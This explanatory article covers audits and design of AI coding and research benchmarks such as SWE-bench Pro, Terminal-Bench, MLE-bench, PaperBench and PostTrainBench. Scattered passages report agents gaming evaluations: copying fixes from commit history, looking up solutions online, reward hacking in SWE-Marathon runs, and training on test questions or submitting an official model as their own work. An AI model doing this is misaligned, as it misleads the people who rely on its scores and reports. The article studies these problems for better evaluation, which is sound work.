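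Engineers also set up a working environment for each project and ran the human fix several times to catch unreliable tests. Reviewers then read the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing and removed any that were irrelevant or too broad.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI describes progress on the public part as a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two scores come from very different setups.

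GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 23.3% when Deng and colleagues limited each attempt to 50 turns and $2. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% under the same limits. It failed 541 tasks and submitted no patch for 394 of them. The paper's main results, which mention no $2 limit, are far higher. GPT-5 at high effort scored 41.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, compared with 17.6% under the limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 43.6%.

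Claude Mythos 5 scored the 80.3% in June 2026, in a test Anthropic ran with its own harness. R&D World lists 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 69.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Measured from 43.6%, the best score rose by about 37 points instead of 57, which is about a third less but still very fast.

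The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, ran several models in one simple harness where the agent can only type terminal commands. OpenAI had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic had reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 4.3-point lead for GPT-5.4. In the shared harness, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, a 6.2-point lead for Opus 4.6. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 37.4% in the simple harness and 52.1% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

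The commercial part gives the best evidence of real improvement, because its code was never public and models can't have memorized the fixes. In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best commercial score with 17.8%, and GPT-5 at high effort had 15.7%. By June 2026 the best was 47.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to a comparison by Wombatech. If Scale AI kept its settings about the same, the success rate on private code more than doubled. The same comparison lists 59.1% as the top score for the public part on Scale AI's standard leaderboard. "The best score on SWE-bench Pro" could therefore mean 47.1%, 59.1% or 80.3%.

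### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI published its audit of the public part on July 8, 2026. The next day it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike a benchmark on which an Anthropic model led GPT-5.5 by more than 20 points. But the audit is detailed enough to judge on its merits, and others had already found similar faults.

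The audit started with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 tasks. It flagged 286 as possibly broken, and OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways.

In the agent-assisted review, agents based on Codex investigated each flagged task. They could read the project's code, run tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. Access to the code matters because a vague description can still be fair if the surrounding code makes the answer clear. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public part.

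In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the human fix before looking at the automated analysis. OpenAI sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two results.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

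- Overly strict tests, which OpenAI called narrow tests in its SWE-bench Verified audit, reject solutions that work.
- Underspecified descriptions, which that audit counted as wide tests, leave out features that the hidden tests check.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

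The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also describes a contradiction in an Open Library task. The task description called for a single space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail. The written instructions caused this failure, although Scale AI's written requirements were supposed to prevent failures of this kind.

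The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and a task with lenient tests is easy to miss because agents rarely fail it.

An independent audit of 100 tasks supports this suspicion. The auditor posted the results in February 2026, the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, and urged people not to switch to it. Unlike OpenAI, the auditor had sampled tasks at random, and found that lenient tests were among the most common problems. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, the agent must let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both relevant tests supply an email address. In another task, only a wrong answer passes. Flipt, a program for switching software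 features on and off, once had a bug that made its "is not one of" rule behave like "is one of". The task's tests date from before the developers fixed the bug, so correct implementations of the rule fail.

OpenAI attributed the faults, like those in SWE-bench Verified, to tests that programmers wrote to check their own changes. It therefore wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. It didn't name a replacement when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

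Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June for a different reason. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. CAIS also found that agents could reach solutions from inside the test environment, and released a patched version. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a model for scientific work, changed the official environment for the same reason before testing its own model.

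People moved away from SWE-bench Pro gradually, and Anthropic still reported a score for Claude Opus 5 later in July. But GPT-6 Astra had no SWE-bench Pro score when OpenAI released it in September, according to Morph, a software company whose blog tracks the results.

### Why broken tasks can raise a score

If honest agents failed every broken task, they could score at most 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks, or 65.9% by the engineers' count. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some broken tasks.

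It passed about 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, it would still have passed 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the agents identified, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers identified.

Low-coverage tests, which account for about 30 tasks in the agents' review and about 69 in the engineers', can explain some of these passes. An agent that solved every sound task and passed every low-coverage one would score 76.7% by the agents' count and 75.4% by the engineers', below Mythos 5's 80.3%. Mythos 5 therefore also passed at least 26 tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', that were supposed to be unfair to honest agents.

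These passes could come from good guesses or memorized fixes, as with SWE-bench Verified. The model could also have found fixes in a project's history, or OpenAI's reviewers could have been too harsh. The published results aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

The faults therefore push scores in both directions, and by different amounts for different agents. An agent that solves all 531 tasks that the agents' review found sound and fails the 200 broken ones would score 72.6%. Another that solves only 425 of the sound tasks but passes 150 of the broken ones, because it has seen the fixes or because the tests are lenient, would score 78.7% and rank higher despite being the worse programmer. It isn't safe to assume that faults make agents look worse than they are on SWE-bench Pro, though that was a reasonable starting assumption for SWE-bench Verified.

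In a possible example from Artificial Analysis's own results, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the company's other coding tests. Strict tests might by chance have lowered GPT-5.5's score more than its rivals' scores, or the rivals might have gained more from copying, but a single score isn't enough to tell which.

### Suites proposed in 2026

Several newer suites address the faults of SWE-bench Pro, mostly by using tasks that experienced programmers wrote specifically for the benchmark or by grading more than whether the tests pass. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index with one of these suites, Datacurve's DeepSWE.

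Cognition built FrontierCode, which tests whether an agent's work is good enough to merge into a real project. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, spending about 40 hours on each, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task by hand. The Extended set contains all 150 tasks, Main contains the hardest 100, and Diamond contains the hardest 50.

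FrontierCode grades each patch against a rubric of weighted criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains the updated version's scoring, in which a patch gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. The final score is the average of five runs. Agents may use the internet, but a run gets zero if the graders find that the agent looked up the solution. Cognition also publishes a simple pass rate, separate from the rubric score.

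Cognition reports that its grading accepts bad patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro's does. Cognition measured this itself, and it sells coding agents that compete with the ones it grades. But graders who will reject code that passes the tests address the problem METR found when maintainers reviewed patches from SWE-bench Verified.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode's Diamond set, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, the same three models scored 80.0%, 69.2% and 58.6%. Diamond leaves far more room for improvement, and it separates Fable 5 from Opus 4.8 by 15.9 points even though it has only 50 tasks. Epoch AI's chart uses FrontierCode's 100-task Main set, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the Diamond scores.

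*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests whether agents can keep working for a very long time, using 20 tasks in software engineering and related fields. An average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and the longest used 877 million. The best current agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Reviewers looked for shortcuts in the tests and environments before the release, and the team added several layers of checks, but agents still attempted reward hacking in 13.8% of runs.

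SWE-Marathon has so few tasks that each is worth 5 points, and an agent that solves 30% of them has a standard error of about 10 points. The benchmark can show that agents still fail to complete most very long projects, but not which of two similar agents is better at them.

Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, also measures code quality. Its "tasteful" solve rate takes style and design into account, using task-specific rubrics and the judgment of language models, while its "basic" solve rate leaves them out. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 7, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Fable 5 had the highest tasteful rate, 29.1%, and Opus 4.8 had 25.0%.

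Three weeks later, Ehrenberg announced that Snorkel AI now ran three trials per model and used a panel of judge models to make grades more consistent. GPT-5.5's tasteful rate rose from 15.9% to 29.5%, while Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each gained between 5 and 6 points. The new table also lists each model's reasoning effort, so the judges may not be the only cause of the gains. GPT-5.5 came within about 5 points of Fable 5 without any change to the model. Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol now shared first place with 34.7%.

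## Terminal-Bench, from version 1 to version 4

SWE-bench and its successors test whether an agent can change an existing program. Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Its first tasks included configuring networks, analyzing data, playing games and dealing with security flaws.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computing research, released Terminal-Bench in May 2025. By November 2026 it was on its sixth version, 4.1. The leading score was 43.2% on version 1.0 in May 2025, 83.4% on version 2.1 in June 2026, 34.4% on version 3.0 in July 2026 and 67.2% on version 4.0 in November 2026. The score fell between versions 2.1 and 3.0 because the team had replaced the tasks with harder ones. It now plans to keep revising the tasks indefinitely.

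### What a task consists of

A Terminal-Bench task has four parts, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes:

- The *container* is an isolated computer system with its own files and programs, where the agent works.
- The *instruction* is a text that tells the agent what to achieve.
- The *tests* are the verifier. They run after the agent stops.
- The *reference solution*, or oracle, is a worked example that completes the task and shows that it is possible.

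Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, describes a task from the earlier versions. The agent has to train a model on a folder of Yelp reviews using fastText, a library for sorting text into categories. The model must be smaller than 150 MB, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews that the agent can't see, and be saved as `/app/model.bin`.

The agent can choose its own settings and try as many as it has time for, because the tests examine only the finished model. As in SWE-bench, the agent must pass every test to get any credit, so an accuracy of 0.61 earns nothing.

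Terminal-Bench's tests, unlike SWE-bench's, are written only to grade agents, so they don't have to depend on one programmer's choice of function name. But a task author can still write tests that don't match the instruction, and the container adds new ways for a good attempt to fail.

The team also built a simple agent called Terminus so that people could compare models without the influence of each company's own harness. Its only tool is a terminal window, which the model controls by sending keystrokes.

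### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

Version 1.0 had 80 handwritten tasks, each with a solution that a person had checked. The Terminal-Bench team planned to add several hundred more in the following months, but no later version has had more than 89 tasks.

One original task was to fit two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of light used to identify materials. The data file gave wavelengths in nanometers instead of the usual unit, wavenumbers. Terminus looked for the peaks where they would be in wavenumbers, got impossible results such as negative peak heights, and reported that it was checking whether the results made sense.

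Claude Opus 4 scored 43.2% within days of the launch, the lowest score on its model card. Merrill and Shaw (2025), two of the benchmark's creators, took the low score as a sign that Terminal-Bench was still useful while other benchmarks were becoming saturated.

Less than six months later, Terminal-Bench 2.0 replaced the first version. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that they wanted harder tasks because agents were improving, and that users had found faults in the old ones. A solution to the `download-youtube` task, for example, could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defenses against automated downloads.

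People and language models checked all 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to Snorkel AI, which contributes tasks and funding to the benchmark, the team dropped trivial tasks, including a "Hello World" exercise, and was confident that a capable enough agent could score close to 100%. Harbor, the new harness released with version 2.0, can run many containers at once on rented computers. Its task format prevents some common errors in the old one. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* mentions task authors who copied the tests into the container's template, where an agent could have read them.

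Agents solved 20–30% of the version 2.0 tasks during development. The best agents solved 75–80% by the time Snorkel AI interviewed Alex Shaw about the benchmark, when the team was looking for version 3.0 tasks.

The Terminal-Bench team reported several cases of cheating and reward hacking on its leaderboard. Agents most often reward hacked by finding solutions on the internet, which they can access while they work. The team now requires a full record of every successful attempt, scores any attempt that involved reward hacking as zero, and removes submissions that involved cheating.

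### How memory and processor limits change a score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that, even without cheating, scores depended on the computers that ran the test. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores on version 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because containers crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

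Each task in version 2.0 has a recommended amount of memory and processor power. Container software has separate settings for the amount it reserves for a container and the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief jump in memory use could end an attempt. The company that hosted the official leaderboard's containers let them temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

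Anthropic then ran the whole suite under six settings, from the strict limits (1x) to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Limit, compared with the recommended amount | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the limits had no effect. Between 1x and 3x, the crash rate fell by almost two-thirds but the pass rate barely moved, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, the crash rate fell by only another 1.6 points, but the pass rate rose by almost 4 points because the extra memory helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

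The task `bn-fit-modify`, which requires fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), shows how resource limits affect what a score measures. Some AI models begin by installing large data-science libraries, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves in standard Python, which needs far less memory. Tight limits therefore favor agents that use few resources, while generous limits favor agents that make good use of large tools. Both abilities are worth measuring, but readers can't tell which one a score reflects unless they know the limits.

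The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of those tasks ten times each, and agents with five times the standard memory scored 1.54 points higher.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish both the reserved amount and the shutdown limit for each task, far enough apart to prevent unnecessary crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels don't differ significantly. For version 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Until benchmarks publish both figures, Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps smaller than 3 points. The study's main weakness is that it rigorously tested only Anthropic's own models, so the size of the effect on others is uncertain.

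Scores also vary by chance, even on identical computers. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

### Version 2.1: repairs to 28 tasks

In May 2026, the team released version 2.1, which kept the 89 tasks but changed 28 of them. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes three kinds of fault. Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had changed since the team built the tasks. Eight gave agents too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In `query-optimize`, for example, the instruction asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

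Users reported many of these faults. The Chinese AI company Z.AI had made its own corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, which contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs.

Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, gained the most. Its score rose by 12.1 points, or about 11 more tasks, although the model was the same. Every task in version 2.1 was solved by at least one agent. The careful checks before version 2.0 had therefore missed faults in almost a third of the suite, and the belief that agents could score close to 100% had been too optimistic.

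But the faults had little effect on the ranking, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re). Its audit compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Version 2.0 was therefore probably good enough for choosing between agents, but a measurement of how much an agent had improved could have been wrong by 12 points.

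Buchanan and colleagues also found that time limits affect scores. When they moved an OpenAI model from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2, the successor to Terminus, its score on version 2.1 fell by as much as 29.9 points. More time closed the gap, so the model was slower in Terminus 2 but no less capable. The gap between the two harnesses is usually much smaller. On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2.

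By October 2026, three models had scored above 85% on version 2.1 in tests by Vals AI, which has since stopped running it on new models. Artificial Analysis lists 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Version 3.0: new tasks and two containers

Version 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 new tasks in seven fields. The Terminal-Bench team wanted to distinguish between the best agents again and include more kinds of work. Agents now have to produce files such as musical scores, designs for physical parts, formal mathematical proofs and database snapshots. The tasks are also much bigger. The median task has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, according to *Continuous Benchmarks* by Ryan Marten, the project's lead.

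At launch, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 34.4%, and Claude Fable 5 had 33.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1%, down from 78.9% on version 2.1.

A task that no agent can solve may be hard or may be broken, and the pass rate looks the same in both cases. Justin Bauer, a senior reviewer for the benchmark, describes how the team tried to tell them apart in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026):

- Automated reviewers graded each task against 35 criteria, including whether someone could work out the tests from the instruction alone.
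- The reference solution had to pass, and an agent that did nothing had to fail.
- Strong agents attempted the task, and people read the records to see why they failed.
- Other agents had orders to cheat, and the authors closed the loopholes that they found.

Bauer then looked for impossible tasks that had passed all these checks and found a small number. In some, the tests still didn't match the instruction, and in others the time limit was too short. Before the launch, the team fixed many of the problems he reported and left others for the next version.

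The tests used to run in the container where the agent had worked. An agent could tamper with the tests or the programs they relied on, and regrading the work required that container in its final state. Version 3.0 runs the tests in a second container. When the agent stops, the harness copies the required output files from the agent's container, stores them, and loads them into the test container.

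This allows *regrading*, which means running new tests on an agent's saved work. If the fastText task used this design and the team found a mistake in how the tests calculated accuracy, they could load the stored `model.bin` into a container with the corrected tests and grade it again without rerunning the agent. The agent never saw the original tests, so they couldn't have affected its work. But if the instruction or the time limit changed, the agent might have acted differently, so the team would have to run it again.

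Regrading saves a lot of money. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, running the suite costs from about $100 for GPT-6 Luna to $9,600 for Claude Sonnet 5. The 22 entries that list a cost total about $80,000.

Agents still have internet access in version 3.0. The team tells them not to look for solutions to the specific task, and calls this instruction "surprisingly effective".

### Version 4.0: higher limits and retired tasks

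Version 4.0 followed in August 2026 and added no tasks. The Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Of the eight, two were saturated, two were refused by models, two had public solutions, and two had quality or compatibility problems that the team couldn't resolve.

The team counts a task as saturated when every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it in all five attempts. In the GPT-5.6 family, for example, all three classes (Sol, Terra and Luna) must do this before the team can retire a task, even though Luna solved only 14.3% of version 3.0. The rule is deliberately cautious and keeps any task that only the strongest models always solve, because such a task still separates them from the others.

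Version 4.0 also responded to Anthropic's study. Gian Segato, who wrote the study, devised a method for calibrating Terminal-Bench's resource limits. The team first ran the tasks with far more memory, processor power and time than they needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time.

This makes scores less dependent on the test setup, but working quickly or cheaply no longer improves an agent's pass rate. On the Snorkel AI leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.2% for about $600 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% for about $6,200. Some limits remain, and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length. The team had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs.

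By October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 64.8%, and Claude Opus 5 had 53.9%. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* put Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

### What the version numbers mean

Version 4.0 might look like a minor update, since it uses the same tasks as 3.0 apart from the eight it dropped. The team called it 4.0 because it had adopted *semantic versioning*, a convention from software in which the position of the number that changes shows how much a change affects users. A Terminal-Bench version has three numbers, and each tells people what to do with their old results:

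- If the first number changes, they must **rerun** the agents on the changed tasks. Version 4.0 raised the time limits, so agents could now finish work that they had previously abandoned.
- If the second changes, they must **regrade** the stored work. Making an overly strict test more lenient is an example.
- If the third changes, they can **reuse** the old results, for instance after a correction to the documentation.

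The suite and each of its tasks have their own version numbers. The largest change to any single task determines how the suite's number changes. Harbor compares the old and new versions of the suite and reruns or regrades only the tasks that need it.

The team has since released version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as 4.0. It fixes some verifiers and makes them harder to exploit, according to Snorkel AI. Under the rules, existing results only need regrading.

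### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same approach to research. Scientists proposed 920 tasks based on their own work, and 70 made it into version 0.1, which covers the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. At launch, Terminal-Bench-Science reported scores of 30.0% for Claude Opus 5, 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21.4% for Claude Fable 5, based on three attempts per task. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1%, according to Snorkel AI.

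### The case for and against continuous revision

Marten argues that benchmarks need maintenance like any other software. He says teams spend months building a benchmark, then release it and hope nobody notices the bugs. Agents eventually solve every task that isn't broken, and everyone moves on to a new benchmark. He would rather release tasks early, let users find the faults, and keep fixing, adding and removing tasks.

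Terminal-Bench's history supports him. The checks before versions 2.0 and 3.0 were thorough but still missed faults that people found later. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, kept its known faults.

The drawback is that scores change meaning whenever the first part of the version number changes. The table compares results for seven models on versions 3.0 and 4.0. The 3.0 scores are from the launch, except Claude Opus 5's, which comes from Snorkel AI.

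| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% | +11.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |

Removing eight tasks can't alone explain the largest gains. Fable 5's 33.8% on version 3.0 is equivalent to 25 of the 74 tasks. Even if it had failed all eight removed tasks, those 25 would be only 37.9% of the remaining 66. At least 6.6 points of its gain must therefore come from the repairs, the higher limits, different settings or chance. Sol and Fable 5 were almost tied on version 3.0, but Fable 5 leads by 7.2 points on version 4.0. Both 4.0 scores have a margin of ±3.8 points, so part of the lead could be chance.

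The calibration method came from an Anthropic engineer, and Anthropic's models had the two largest gains. This is weak evidence of favoritism, since Sonnet 5 did worse and Opus 4.8 gained less than Sol. But the choice of limits can affect companies differently, and Anthropic and OpenAI both helped pay for the leaderboard runs, so it helps that the team publishes its limits and discusses each fix in the open.

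Removing saturated tasks lowers scores. Opus 5.5 solves the equivalent of about 43 of the 66 tasks in version 4.0. If the team retired ten tasks that every current model always solves, Opus 5.5 would drop from 64.8% to about 58.5% without getting worse. If the team keeps replacing easy tasks with hard ones, the best score could stay around 50% for years while agents improve greatly.

Rerunning old models on each new version would solve much of this problem, but it's expensive, and companies eventually withdraw old models. The oldest of the 23 models on Snorkel AI's version 4.0 leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, so the leaderboard covers only about four months of releases. Artificial Analysis has run some older models on version 4.0, including Llama 4 Scout.

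For choosing between current agents, continuously revising a benchmark is clearly better than letting it go out of date. For measuring progress, revision works only if each score comes with its full version number and enough models have scores on both the old and new versions at every major change. The version number doesn't show how much changed, since version 3.0 replaced every task and version 4.0 mostly adjusted existing ones.

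## Research-engineering tests that last hours or days

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents up to eight hours for a task, but they still either pass or fail. Pass-or-fail scoring suits research engineering badly. Research engineers build, train and improve machine-learning models, and a model with 91% accuracy is better than one with 88%, even if both are good enough to use. From late 2024 on, several teams built tests in which agents do this work for hours or days, and most of these tests measure how good the result is.

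AI companies also had a safety reason to want such tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that track whether models can do AI research on their own, and Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) offered *MLE-bench* as one way to measure this.

The time a skilled person needs is a better guide to how demanding a task is than an agent's running time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty operations. The tests below therefore usually come with some estimate of that human time.

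### MLE-bench

In a Kaggle competition, teams are given a dataset and a metric and compete to build the model whose predictions score best on hidden data. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished competitions, dropped the less carefully vetted ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They estimated that, excluding model training time, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of them, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for 15.

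The agent gets the competition's description and data, a machine with one GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models) and up to 24 hours. It hands in a file of predictions. It can check whether the file is valid, but it can't see the score.

Kaggle's final rankings serve as the human baseline, so nobody had to hire experts. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one in the original competition. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more teams, but the top 40% is enough when there are fewer than 250. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The comparison with humans is rough because human competitors often had weeks or months, agents can use newer techniques, and most tasks use a new split between training and test data.

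In the first tests, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts using AIDE, a harness made for Kaggle competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts in AIDE, 4.4% in OpenHands and 0.8% in a third harness. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution, while the other two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes.

Extra attempts helped more than extra time. With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. Raising GPT-4o's time limit from 24 to 100 hours increased its score from 8.7% to 11.8%. Taking away its GPU made no clear difference, which suggests it made little use of the hardware.

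Winning Kaggle solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. Chan and colleagues tested for this by rewriting all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognize. GPT-4o scored 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. They found no sign that memorization had inflated its results, but they did not rule it out for later models.

A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported medals in 43.56% of attempts on the full benchmark. *EurekAgent* (2026) reported 85.71% in June 2026, but this was six medals in seven selected competitions, with one run each. The two scores are therefore a poor measure of progress between the papers.

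By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced many saturated or uninformative tasks with problems from 2025 and 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new version, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 problems, including the most informative of the old ones. Agents may now submit up to three times and see their test scores. Their final score is their percentile rank against strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power, instead of against human competitors. OpenAI considers the new version more informative than the original, but also closer to saturation.

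### RE-Bench and PaperBench

METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks, with time limits of up to eight hours. On most tasks, a scoring function gives the agent an exact score for its current solution. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents scored higher than the experts early on, but the experts overtook them when both had more time.

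OpenAI's PaperBench gives agents no scoring function. Agents have to reproduce the results of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field. An agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code without looking at theirs. When it finishes, the harness runs its code on a new machine, which makes made-up results easier to detect.

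Each paper is scored with a tree of criteria. The whole paper is at the top, its main contributions are one level down, and at the bottom are the leaves, 8,316 small criteria across the 20 papers. Each leaf passes or fails, and each item above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has a new method with a weight of 3 and a comparison with older methods with a weight of 1. An agent that earns half the credit for the method and none for the comparison scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 37.5%. Some leaves cover whether the code is correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper, so an agent can earn credit for good code even if its experiments fail.

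Each tree took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. Grading one attempt by hand takes tens of hours, so a language model grades the leaves for about $66 per attempt. Starace and colleagues compared its grades with those of human experts, and it scored 0.83 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy.

For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues hired eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Together they made three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with full results, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. Picking the best of three human attempts favors the humans, and three papers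 are too few to measure the gap precisely.

Across all 20 papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 21.0%, and o1 had 13.2%. Most models stopped early and reported that they were done or stuck. In a second harness that didn't let them stop early, o1 rose to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%.

Both human comparisons used models from 2024, and neither benchmark is among the five tests of AI research ability in OpenAI's September 2026 system card. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a selection of PaperBench's tasks, checked only the code, and stopped each agent after an hour. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's scores on the code-only version and on the full benchmark, so the code-only version is a poor substitute for the full one.

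### PostTrainBench

*Post-training* turns a raw language model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this by themselves. An agent gets a small raw model, a target test such as school math problems, one GPU and ten hours. It has to find or make its own training data and choose its methods. The benchmark pairs each of four raw models with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations.

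The natural comparison is with the official version of each model, which its developers post-trained. The overall score weights the seven tests so that closing the whole gap between the raw and official models on any one of them adds about 6.2 points. Raw models average 7.5% and official models 51.1%.

Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2%. About a third of its gain over the raw models came from function calling, in which a model must write an exact command for another program. Raw models succeeded at this 1.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% after Opus 4.6 had trained them. But showing the raw models a few worked examples raised their average score to 18.1%, so much of what the agents achieved may have been teaching the models to answer in the right format.

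Agents sometimes did better than a model's developers on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while the official version scored 67%. However, Google had to make its model good at many things, while the agent had to improve it at only one.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting an official model as their own work. A language model checks for this, and any run it flags gets the raw model's score.

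Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists results from November for one raw model, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the raw model and 44.8% for the official one, so it closed 79% of the gap between them. Opus 4.6 had closed 36%, but on a broader test that covered all four raw models.

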